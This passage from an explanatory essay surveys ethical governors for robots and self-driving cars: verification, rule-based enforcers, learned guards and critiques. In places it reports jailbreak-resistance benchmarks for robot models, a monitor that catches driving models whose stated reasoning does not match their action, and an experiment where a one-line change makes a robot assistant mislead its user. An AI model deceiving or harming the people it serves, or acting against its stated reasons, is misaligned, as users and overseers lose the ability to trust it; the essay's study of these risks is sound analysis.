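This is weaker than proving that the aircraft always follows the rule. Returning to base and landing both risk a collision with another aircraft, the most serious violation in the scenario, but landing also breaks the low-flying rule and risks hitting objects on the ground. A faulty program that chose to land would still pass all four checks, because returning to base breaks an equally serious principle. Dennis and colleagues note that proving more properties of the same kind can establish that the aircraft always picks the most ethical plan.

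The rule also depends only on whether a plan might break a principle, not on how likely or severe the harm would be. Suppose the car in the running case had three principles of equal rank, each against harming one of the three people. Braking in the lane (option A) and swerving at the cyclist (option B) would each break one principle. Swerving into the tree (option C) would break two, so the car would reject it even if the risk to both people were one in a thousand, and a model checker could still prove that the car applies the rule perfectly. Options A and B would tie, and some other part of the software would have to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist.

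Some researchers are trying to include risk in what they verify. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks risk-based ethical decision models using Petri nets, a mathematical notation for how events follow from conditions.

### False beliefs and wrong rankings

All these proofs take the machine's beliefs and its ranking of harms as given, and show that its choice follows from them. In the running case, a governor might be proven never to accept an avoidable collision with a pedestrian. If the sensors register the pedestrian as a shadow, the car will drive on and the proof will still be valid. This could not happen on the grid, where the robot got its information about who was in danger directly from the simulation. Dennis lists how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as an open question.

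The ranking can also be wrong, as an example in the 2013 paper shows. Its code listing for the brake failure gives the ranks in reverse, presumably by mistake, so that damaging the unmanned aircraft is the most serious violation and hitting the manned one the least. An aircraft using the printed ranks would continue straight ahead into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always chooses the least unethical plan under its policy would still succeed.

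One response is to have the people affected read and approve the ranking. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, and describe a smart home they helped program. The home used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers assigned −1 to having the lights on, because lights use energy, and +10 to people being safe. They expected the home to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave if there was a fire at night.

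The program did not evacuate anyone. People needed the lights to see their way out, but the energy use counted as a bad effect (−1). The program therefore treated the plan as using a bad effect to achieve a good one, and ruled it out. Each value looks reasonable on its own, and the program applied the principle exactly as written. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the energy use as a side effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain of causes that leads to the evacuation.

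Verification checks that engineers built the system correctly, while validation checks that they built the correct system. Model checking can help with both. Dennis and Fisher recommend proving that the program follows its theory and also checking it against scenarios with a known right answer, such as that the home evacuates its occupants in a fire, whatever the time of day. Another proposal, an ethical Turing test, compares a machine's choices with those an ethicist would make. Both methods can catch a reversed ranking or an absurd result about light bulbs, but they cannot validate a choice between the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger, because people disagree about the right answer.

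Even with a sensible ranking and accurate sensors, the simulated world may differ from the real one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot's internal model can be consistent and still be inaccurate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm designed to capture space debris, and checked them by proof and by monitoring the arm as it ran. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

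### The verifiers' reply

A proof can establish that a machine acts "for the right reasons", but Bremner and colleagues concede that no proof can guarantee its actions will turn out well every time in an unpredictable world. Fisher (2015) had made the same point in a talk, saying that verification covers what a system tries to do and why, not what it does. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed dividing the work along these lines, with one component making the ethical decision and separate components supplying the evidence on matters such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the decision on its own and use other methods to establish how accurate the evidence is.

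This defence is reasonable, but "right reasons" claims too much. The proofs show that the machine acts for the reasons in its policy, and somebody else has to show that those reasons are right. Checking every possible decision is more useful for emergencies in which every plan breaks a principle than for ordinary driving. These emergencies are so rare that road tests may never reach that part of the program, and a mistake there could go unnoticed for years. A proof would also help investigators after a crash. If the log showed that the governor had treated the road as empty, they could rule out a faulty choice and concentrate on the sensors.

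### Limits of scale

The number of cases grows very quickly as actions and outcomes are added. The check with four actions and four outcomes has 65,536 combinations. A fifth action raises this to about a million, and adding a fifth outcome as well raises it to more than 33 million. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of the 2016 aircraft took four days, whereas the four checks in the 2013 paper took less than two minutes in total. A manufacturer could accept a four-day check once, before releasing a product. Repeating it after every edit to the rules would be more of a burden, since easy modification is one of the main arguments for a separate governor.

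Whole robots are harder to verify. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers fully formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of their size and partly because they contain learned components. It expects verification to provide some of the evidence. Nine years later, Farrell and colleagues write that systems built from explicit rules are often easier to verify but machine learning usually handles large problems better, and that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved.

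Learned components can also be verified to some extent, however. Farrell and colleagues describe another project, involving an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables on the seabed. Researchers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar, as well as parts of the complete control loop. A governor for a car would need similar work on the software that detects pedestrians and predicts where they will go.

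## Governors built from rules with exceptions, reasons and learned models

The governors that Dennis and her colleagues verified ranked a handful of principles. A robot that works with patients needs many more rules, most of them with exceptions, and nurses and lawyers have to be able to read them. Many robots and cars now also run on learned software, which nobody can check by reading. Governors built since 2025 try to deal with one or both of these problems. How useful they are in an emergency depends on what they do when every option breaks a rule, and on how much the result relies on a learned component.

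### Rules with exceptions

A SLEEC rule is a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rule written as a default with ordered exceptions:

*when C0 then O0, unless C1 in which case O1, unless C2 in which case O2*

Each C is a condition the robot can check, and each O is an obligation it must then fulfil. Later exceptions override earlier ones. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot whose user tells it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, it opens them after all.

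Rules like this are easy to read one at a time, but they can interact badly. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
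- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Software tools can search such rules for faults before anyone builds the robot, and they find two here. If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds, the first rule requires a call that the second forbids. Also, an unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the robot would not call for help.

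Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute and apply it only to people who are responsive. This rule is better than the original, but it now depends on a learned component. The robot must tell whether someone is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply. If the network mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, the rule no longer requires a call.

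The tools can also check a proposed design for the robot against the rules. In one design, the robot spent three minutes fetching ingredients for a meal before it responded to a fall, and it called for help after five minutes. The checker printed this sequence as a counterexample.

None of these tools can guarantee that the list of rules is complete. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) calls a set of rules insufficient if a robot could follow all of them and still do something undesirable, but people have to tell the tool which behaviour is undesirable. If people cannot agree on the rules at all, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot and count that as a good outcome. This is reasonable for a care robot that nobody needs urgently. The same policy would rule out every car that might face the running case, because people disagree about whom the car should endanger.

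### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, by Martina De Sanctis and colleagues, takes the next step and applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. The robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre, and nine rules cover its conduct during exercise, at mealtimes and when someone asks for medical data. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, which produce these responses:

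| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

The enforcer reaches an exception only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions are also true. A patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee therefore falls in the first row, and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would not suspend a session when a patient merely lacked motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, any exception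 whose condition is true displaces the default, so the same rule would stop the robot from continuing as normal. A nurse who approved the rule would need to know which version the robot used.

The enforcer runs beside the robot's own software and repeats a loop:

1. **Monitor.** It reads the robot's sensors and converts the data into conditions, such as "the patient is exercising".
2. **Analyse and plan.** It runs a formal model of the rules on these conditions and obtains a list of obligations.
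3. **Execute.** It translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot, which carries them out ahead of anything it had planned.

The model of the rules is a separate file, so staff can replace it without stopping the robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by giving the conditions random values, and the enforcer produced the expected obligations in all of them. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules accounted for only 1.7 milliseconds of the average. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed small for rule sets of realistic size.

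The perfect score is evidence that the researchers translated the rules into code correctly, because the expected answers came from the same definition of how the rules work. The test did not show whether a robot can tell a tired patient from an injured one, because the test program supplied the conditions directly. It ran on a small wheeled robot that has no means of helping a patient. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which responded correctly in each situation they showed. This prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest.

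A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters in a training session, but in the running case the car would travel another 1.7 m before braking and would hit the pedestrian at about 50 km/h instead of 46.

The enforcer cannot choose between conflicting obligations, so the researchers require people to remove all conflicts beforehand by adding or reordering exceptions. A SLEEC rule for the running case might require the car to brake unless the left lane is empty, in which case it should swerve. Someone would still have to write the exception for a lane with a cyclist in it.

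### Reasons that an adviser can correct

Nobody can foresee every exception. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a governor that people correct case by case. GRACE divides a machine into three parts:

- **The moral module** applies a list of written reasons to the situation and works out which types of action are permitted, such as "protect this information".
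- **The decision-making module** can be almost any AI system. It pursues the machine's goal by choosing a specific action of a permitted type.
- **The guard** checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A moral adviser, either one person or a committee, watches what the machine does. When the machine acts wrongly, the adviser states what it should have done and why. The moral module adds this as a new reason and ranks it above the reasons that led to the mistake.

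Jahn and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary therapy chatbot. The chatbot starts with reasons to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because the patient's location is private, the chatbot may only take actions that protect it, so it does nothing. The adviser objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable danger. The moral module then adds a reason to report such dangers and ranks it above privacy.

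The patient later sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new reason outranks privacy, but it has no ranking against the patient's wishes, because the patient expressed none the first time. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or staying silent, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which selects reporting in the example. The guard then checks that the number to be called is an emergency number.

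As with Arkin's governor, anyone can read the reasons and object to them. But the chatbot began to report danger only after it had failed to do so once, and one extra sentence from the patient reopened the question of whether to report. When the reasons conflict and have no ranking, GRACE leaves the moral choice to the learned system it was supposed to constrain. If a car had a reason against harming each of the three people in the running case, and those reasons were unranked, GRACE would probably permit all three options, and the adviser could correct it only after the crash.

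Like the verified governors, the moral module can reason correctly from false information, for example if the software fails to recognise a threat of self-harm. Jahn and colleagues have built two small implementations, one of which controls a language model, but they have not yet evaluated the full design or tested whether real advisers give good corrections.

### Weighing the violations

Another approach lets the governor break rules but penalizes it for doing so. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of rule-based methods for automated driving, concludes that a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible and be able to justify the violation, ideally with an explanation that others can audit.

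*Mechanical Conscience* gives a general formula for this. Its filter replaces the planner's action *u*₀ with the action *u* that has the lowest value of

(distance from *u* to *u*₀)² + *η* × *Ψ*(*u*)

where *Ψ* adds up the amount by which *u* breaks each rule, multiplied by that rule's weight, and *η* sets how strongly the filter corrects the planner. No action is forbidden outright, so the filter can always pick one, even if every action breaks a rule. In the running case, it would need weights for the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger, which brings back the dispute over the Munich planner. And if *η* is small, the filter may let a violation through because avoiding it would mean changing the planner's action too much.

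*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar planner built at the truck company Torc. Its rules fall into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The planner penalizes breaking a rule far more heavily in a higher tier than in a lower one. Ten times a second, it chooses a path for the next three seconds and records how far that path breaks each rule, so an engineer can later see which rules it broke. On 150 recorded traffic scenarios, it kept the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the human drivers had. It did somewhat worse on a few of them, including the speed limit, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

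This planner treats even a collision as a penalty to be weighed against other goals, so a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency could in principle outweigh a small breach of the rule against collisions. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that the planner is not formally safe. They do not discuss an ethical consequence of their formula, which is that the planner does not count victims. All the rules in a tier share one penalty, which depends on the worst violation at each moment. If the truck is already too close to one person, coming almost as close to a second adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty is based on distance and ignores how badly anyone would be hurt. Gerdes might welcome a planner that does not count victims, but the rules share a penalty to save computing time, not for ethical reasons.

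### A learned estimate inside the governor

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes a governor for robot arms that contains a learned model. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is a small language model that reads a written description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor converts this into a risk score:

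*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U* is the network's uncertainty, or one minus the higher of its two probabilities, and *V* is the variance of those probabilities. The symbolic part compares *R* with a threshold. If *R* is below the threshold, the arm carries out the task, and otherwise it moves to a preset safe pose. The last two terms partly cancel each other, because *V* rises and *U* falls as the network becomes more certain.

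The researchers trained the network on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It classified about 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly, but it labelled 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, about a third, as acceptable. Its performance on new descriptions got worse as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the examples. The governor's trials used written descriptions of tasks for a simulated arm, so they did not test whether it could detect a real person reaching into the arm's path.

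In this design the learned part does undo the guarantee, because the arm goes to its safe pose only if the network gives a dangerous task a high enough value of *p*. The design also depends on the safe pose actually being safe, but if the arm is supporting a patient who has started to slip, moving to that pose might cause the injury.

### Rule checks on learned driving

Many research cars now use end-to-end driving, in which a large neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering and pedal commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that published evidence for the safety of these networks comes mostly from benchmarks, and that formal verification of them is much less developed. Checking each command just before the car executes it removes the need to verify the network.

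In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached such a guard to a trained driving network without changing the network. Four of its rules limit the throttle or apply the brakes when an obstacle is on the planned path, the car is speeding, the light is red, or a pedestrian is in or about to enter the car's way. A fifth prevents the car from steering too sharply for its speed. The guard replaces any command that exceeds these limits with the nearest one within them.

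Most of the limits come from the highest speed from which the car could still stop before reaching a hazard. If the hazard is *d* metres ahead and the car decelerates at *a* m/s², that speed is √(2*ad*). For the pedestrian in the running case it is √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 m/s, so the guard would start to brake a car travelling at 22.2 m/s, regardless of the network's output.

The researchers tested the guard on simulated routes with rare hazards, such as animals on the road. On routes where the hazards looked unfamiliar, the guard raised the success rate, meaning the share of routes the car completed cleanly, from 70.7% to 81.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the guarded car was slower and ran out of time more often. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the guard reduced the success rate slightly,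 from 93.3% to 92.3%. These are useful gains for a simple addition, although the success rates without the guard came from a public leaderboard, not a new run by the same team.

When the network steered into the oncoming lane and left no acceptable command, the guard stopped the car. In the running case, the guard would brake hard, but its rules don't restrict which way the car steers as long as the tyres keep their grip. If the network steered towards the cyclist, the guard would add braking and leave much of the steering unchanged. The learned network would then decide who was hit, which is the decision that advocates of an ethical governor most want to take away from it.

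The guard also gets most of its information, including the detected objects and the planned path, from the network it is checking. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard may miss them too. Radar gives partial protection because the guard treats any solid object on the path as an obstacle, even if the network has not identified it. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the guard braked.

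*SanDRA* (2025) lets a language model propose driving decisions, then checks them against the places other road users could reach and against formal versions of traffic rules. If no decision passes, the car uses a fail-safe manoeuvre. Its designers note that relaxing the traffic rules would be one way to make this happen less often. *EvoPlan* (2026) predicts the results of four possible commands and replaces a choice that would soon break a rule. It extracts its rules from driving data, so errors in the data could carry over into the rules.

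A developer can also use the rules in training and have no governor. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports on a network that first learned by copying expert drivers and then practised with rewards for following the UK Highway Code. After the copying stage, it kept to a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to the experts not always following the rules either. The rewards substantially improved its behaviour around vulnerable road users. This method can prevent emergencies by making the car slow down earlier, but nothing blocks a bad command when the training fails.

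### Robots run by language models

Household and factory robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents one of the newest, from Google DeepMind, as the company's most capable so far. Such a robot can do harm without colliding with anything, for example by putting a soft toy on a hot stove because someone told it to. Engineers call protection against such mistakes semantic safety.

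Google DeepMind uses several layers of protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which stops every hazard by itself. The semantic layer is the closest to an ethical governor. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) study robot constitutions, lists of rules in ordinary language that a model applies when it judges what a robot should do. They generate constitutions from data and use software to amend them. The amendments tend to make the rules more general and can bring the model's judgements closer to people's.

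The ASIMOV benchmark measures this with about 500,000 situations and three million instructions drawn from real scenes and hospital injury reports. A model's score is the share of cases in which it agrees with people about whether something is safe, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Google also trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on examples of this kind, which probably helps their scores.

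Newer versions of the benchmark test more than judgement. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the model that does the reasoning refuses an unsafe command, reports that a task is impossible, or asks a person for help. ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests resistance to prompts designed to trick a robot into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports Google's score for its Gemini 4 Argon model as 99.5%. That is high for a language model, but if it means that one attempt in 200 succeeds, a persistent attacker would soon succeed.

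Refusing, stopping and asking for help are good responses when a robot has time and standing still is harmless, but they do not help a robot that is already holding a slipping patient. Asking a model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" also cannot test how it chooses between two unsafe actions. A model with a constitution would choose an action because it can weigh conflicting rules, and it could give its reasons in plain language. But the same learned model interprets and applies the rules, so there is no separate part whose choices an engineer could prove correct.

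The stated reasons may not match the action either. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a driving model's path fits the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. In the running case, the monitor could catch a car that described braking and then swerved, but not one that described swerving towards the cyclist and then did so.

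## The case against giving robots ethical rules of their own

All of these governors combine predictions about who will get hurt with rules for acting on them. Some critics want to keep such rules out of safety-critical machines. They prefer fixed safety functions, such as automatic braking, and would leave ethical decisions to the people who design a machine and choose where to use it. In Moor's terms, they accept implicit ethical agents but not explicit ones. The critics now include Alan Winfield, who built the consequence engine.

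### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that anyone who builds an ethical robot has also done most of the work of building an unethical one. They imagine a woman betting on which cup a swindler has hidden a ball under. Her robot assistant can see through the cups. To help her, it has to predict which cup she will choose, how she will respond to advice and whether she will like the result. With the same abilities, the robot could also win the money for its maker or make her lose.

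The researchers staged the game with two NAO robots and two buttons on the floor in place of the cups. One NAO played the woman and walked towards a button without knowing whether it was the right one. The other, the assistant, received the right answer at the start of each trial. About once a second, the assistant's governor went through these steps:

1. It worked out from the player's direction which button she was heading for.
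2. It considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the player would go wherever it pointed.
3. It gave each robot a score, *q* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is that robot's predicted final distance from the wrong button in metres. The score is 0.08 at the wrong button and 0.92 half a metre away.
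4. It turned the scores into a single value for each action and chose the action with the highest value, as long as the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions of the assistant by changing the one line of code that sets this value.

| Version | Value of an action | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
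| Ethical | The player's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Walks to the right button itself | Walks to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The assistant behaved this way in all the runs the researchers show, three for each combination. In a 2018 post for Robohub, Winfield wrote that it was hardly surprising the change was so easy, because helping a person and harming her depend on the same predictions. The aggressive version also worked only if the player followed the assistant's advice, which the researchers had programmed the player to do. A real person might stop listening after losing twice.

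### Whether better security is enough

Winfield's post describes three ways someone might make a robot's ethical rules harmful. A manufacturer might program its robots to exploit vulnerable customers. An owner or technician might choose a harmful setting, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker might alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars, which Winfield considers the most serious risk.

Each remedy has a drawback. Fixing the rules permanently in the code would prevent harmful settings, but it would give up the easy editing that De Sanctis and colleagues count as an advantage. Winfield suggests protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot check them with a secure server. In their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield propose disabling a robot that fails this check, so an attacker who blocked the server could stop every car in a fleet, perhaps in moving traffic.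 In a later post, Winfield proposes letting the robot carry on without its ethical rules, so the same attacker could switch them off. He expects determined hackers to steal the encryption keys anyway, and encryption doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, who already has the keys. Formal verification doesn't help either, because a proof covers only the code that engineers checked, not code that someone installed later.

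The obvious reply is that people can tamper with any safety function. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) brings together eight researchers with different views on ethical machines. One, Erica Neely, observes that someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person below, yet nobody tries to make all objects light. Winfield, another of the eight, accepts that any robot can be hacked, but argues that ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because all their rules are in a few lines of code, "a single point of vulnerability".

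For cars, Neely's reply largely succeeds. An attacker could make a car with no ethical governor steer towards pedestrians by reversing the sign of its ordinary planner's penalty for coming close to them. Reversing a governor's rule might do less damage, depending on which actions the governor can choose from. In the running case, a governor that picked the highest total risk would choose option A, braking in the lane, which is what Gerdes recommends. The same governor would be dangerous if it could also choose to accelerate.

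Adam Poulsen proposes a design that would limit the damage. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering, to respect her independence, but locks her out when its sensors detect that she is about to hit something. The safety function always takes priority, so a hacker who changed only the ethical rules could not make the wheelchair run anyone over. But a governor that can never override automatic braking can't make the vehicle swerve either, so it could do little when harm is unavoidable.

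The reply is weaker for robots that give advice or care. A robot that pointed someone to the wrong cup would pass any collision test. To protect people from this kind of harm, a robot needs a model of what they want and whom they trust, and a dishonest company would exploit that same model. In 2018, leaving out the ethical rules might have kept such knowledge out of the robot. Leaving them out would achieve less now, because the language models that run many newer robots already contain a good deal of it.

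### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield once wrote, in an introductory book on robotics, that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he described a "slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and thanked Michael Fisher for arguing with him until he took the idea seriously. In 2025, he explained what had persuaded him. Someone who stops a stranger from walking into a hole needs both good intentions and the ability to predict what the stranger will do. Robot simulators, already common in research, could make that kind of prediction for a robot.

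The main hazard he discussed in 2013 was that people might think ethical robots deserved rights, but he considered the benefits far greater. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he asked whether we would be morally compelled to build such robots if we could.

The shell game experiment changed Winfield's view of the risks. In February 2018, a week after Vanderelst presented it at a conference in New Orleans, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but "Now I'm not so sure". He had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars, even under strong regulation. In 2019 he still valued the research as a way of studying moral behaviour, but he thought any practical use should begin with public consultation, followed by stricter verification and oversight than other robots receive.

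In June 2025 he gave a talk at Cranfield University called "How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't". He said that the ethics of the people who make and use robots was a much more pressing concern than ethics for the robots. In line with that view, he has co-authored new standards on ethical risk assessment and transparency, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

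Winfield used to think ethical robots were impossible, but he now thinks they are possible and probably unwise. His argument relies on his judgement of what attackers would do, since there are no ethical robots in use to attack.

### Computation and moral judgement

Other critics argue that machines cannot make ethical decisions, even by following ethical rules. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a computer only manipulates symbols, which programmers and users give meaning. Labelling a picture "cat" gives a machine no knowledge of real cats. Values such as dignity are harder still, because people understand them through history, upbringing and reflection on what makes a good life, which a list of numbers cannot capture. Evans and colleagues conclude that people who believe machines can make ethical decisions may start to hold the machines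 accountable.

These researchers also developed Ethical Valence Theory, however, and they still want constraints in the software. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve. It has no concept of age or sex, but its program makes it serve young men and never old women. This is discrimination even though the machine has no prejudice. Someone therefore has to limit what the machine can do, whether or not it understands the limits.

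Their 2023 design for cars contains more ethical rules than their earlier one. The weight given to each road user now affects ordinary driving as well as emergencies, so a car slows down or keeps further away from someone with a stronger claim to safety. One set of rules also forbids a car from endangering people who had no part in creating the dilemma it faces, which would exclude option B in the running case.

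Their objection therefore shows that the machine should not be called a moral agent, but it gives no reason to remove the machine's rules. The objection is stronger when a rule contains words that need interpretation. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, cites a rule of engagement from Kosovo that let soldiers open fire on someone who "is about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent the act. A weapon following this rule would have to judge a stranger's intentions, whereas the e-puck robots only had to measure the distance to a hole.

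Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, also doubts that machines could develop a moral sense. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of mammals, which feel distress when they or their young are in danger. A robot feels neither pain nor guilt, so Sharkey asks how it could care about anyone or learn from doing wrong. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build care robots, reply in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that feelings often lead people to behave badly. They think a robot has to recognise other people's feelings but doesn't need its own. The Andersons' argument is stronger for road emergencies, where a human driver has no time for compassion or guilt to improve the decision.

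Sharkey would describe existing systems more modestly, calling Winfield's robots safe rather than ethical and Arkin's governor a "military situation advisor". She also reports a stricter test from Miller and colleagues, under which a machine's decision is ethical only if the machine could reconsider it afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. A governor that passed this test would be a worse safety component, because any proof about its choices would no longer hold once it rewrote its rules.

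### Who answers for the decision

Sharkey worries that calling a machine "ethical" or "humane" makes it easier to forget the people responsible for it, and encourages others to give it decisions it is not competent to make. Her view of responsibility follows the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who gives the example of a landmine. The people who designed and laid the mine are responsible for the explosion, even if it happens long after they have gone. They would still be responsible if the mine assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have written the rules for that assessment.

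The builders of ethical machines mostly agree that responsibility lies with people. The Andersons want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers. Dennis and colleagues note that their verified consequence engine cannot work out ethical priorities for itself, so someone outside the machine has to decide them. Written rules that record their source, as Arkin's do, can also make the responsible people easier to find, whereas a network that learned to drive from examples contains no such record.

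This reply shows that responsibility can stay with people, but not that it will. Suppose a governor ranks the passenger's safety above a pedestrian's and the pedestrian dies. The programmer can say that a committee approved the ranking, the committee can say that it relied on the maker's estimates of harm, and the fleet's owner can say that the governor made the decision. Responsibility is clear only if a specific person or company approved the rules and agreed to answer for them. The same is true of a car without a governor, so the objection supports assigning responsibility clearly in both cases.

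### Keeping robots out of moral situations

Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of positions that require moral understanding. Her examples include weapons that choose whom to kill and robots that look after children or older people. Even a robot bartender might have to decide who has had enough to drink. Part of her argument in 2017 was that every "ethical" robot worked only in a narrow setting. That part is weaker now that robots running on language models can judge a much wider range of situations, although their judgements can still be wrong.

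Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that a machine can also be involved in life-and-death decisions without making them. Corti, for example, is an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. They add that engineers have always dealt with dangerous products by adding safety features, such as blade guards on lawnmowers, or by restricting their use, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

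Fabio Fossa replies in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that Corti avoids a moral role only because a person completes the task. If a hospital or car company automates the whole task, it also automates whatever moral decisions the task involves. Safety features are not always enough, either. Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a seriously ill patient who is of sound mind and has decided to stop eating. The robot could seriously wrong her by feeding her, even if it did not injure her.

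Restricting use works well when people can do without the machine or take over from it. Nobody can take over from a car just before a collision, but its makers can still restrict where and how fast it drives. The Andersons would go further than many critics and ban machines from acting autonomously wherever people disagree about the right behaviour. Taken literally, that rule would keep self-driving cars off any road where they might have to choose between two people.

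If such cars are allowed on the road, leaving out ethical rules does not make them neutral, because their behaviour still reflects priorities, as the Munich planner with no risk term showed. That doesn't mean the machine has to reason about ethics while it drives. Its makers can decide on the priorities beforehand, publish them and build them in as fixed behaviour. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, takes roughly this view of trolley cases. He thinks the law should determine what the car does and the car should work out only the facts.

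A car that always brakes in its lane fits this description. It has no ranking of people for a hacker to reverse, and its maker can state the rule in one sentence and answer for it. But the car would hit the pedestrian even when the lane beside it was empty. Each exception added to prevent this would make the fixed rule more like the governor it was meant to replace.

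## How often a real choice arises, and whether the machine can see it in time

A rule that a car always brakes in its lane needs exceptions only if braking is sometimes the wrong response in an emergency and the car can recognise those emergencies before it hits someone. Crash records give a rough idea of how often such emergencies occur, and investigators have reconstructed a few collisions in enough detail to show what the software detected and when.

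### Looking for dilemmas in crash records

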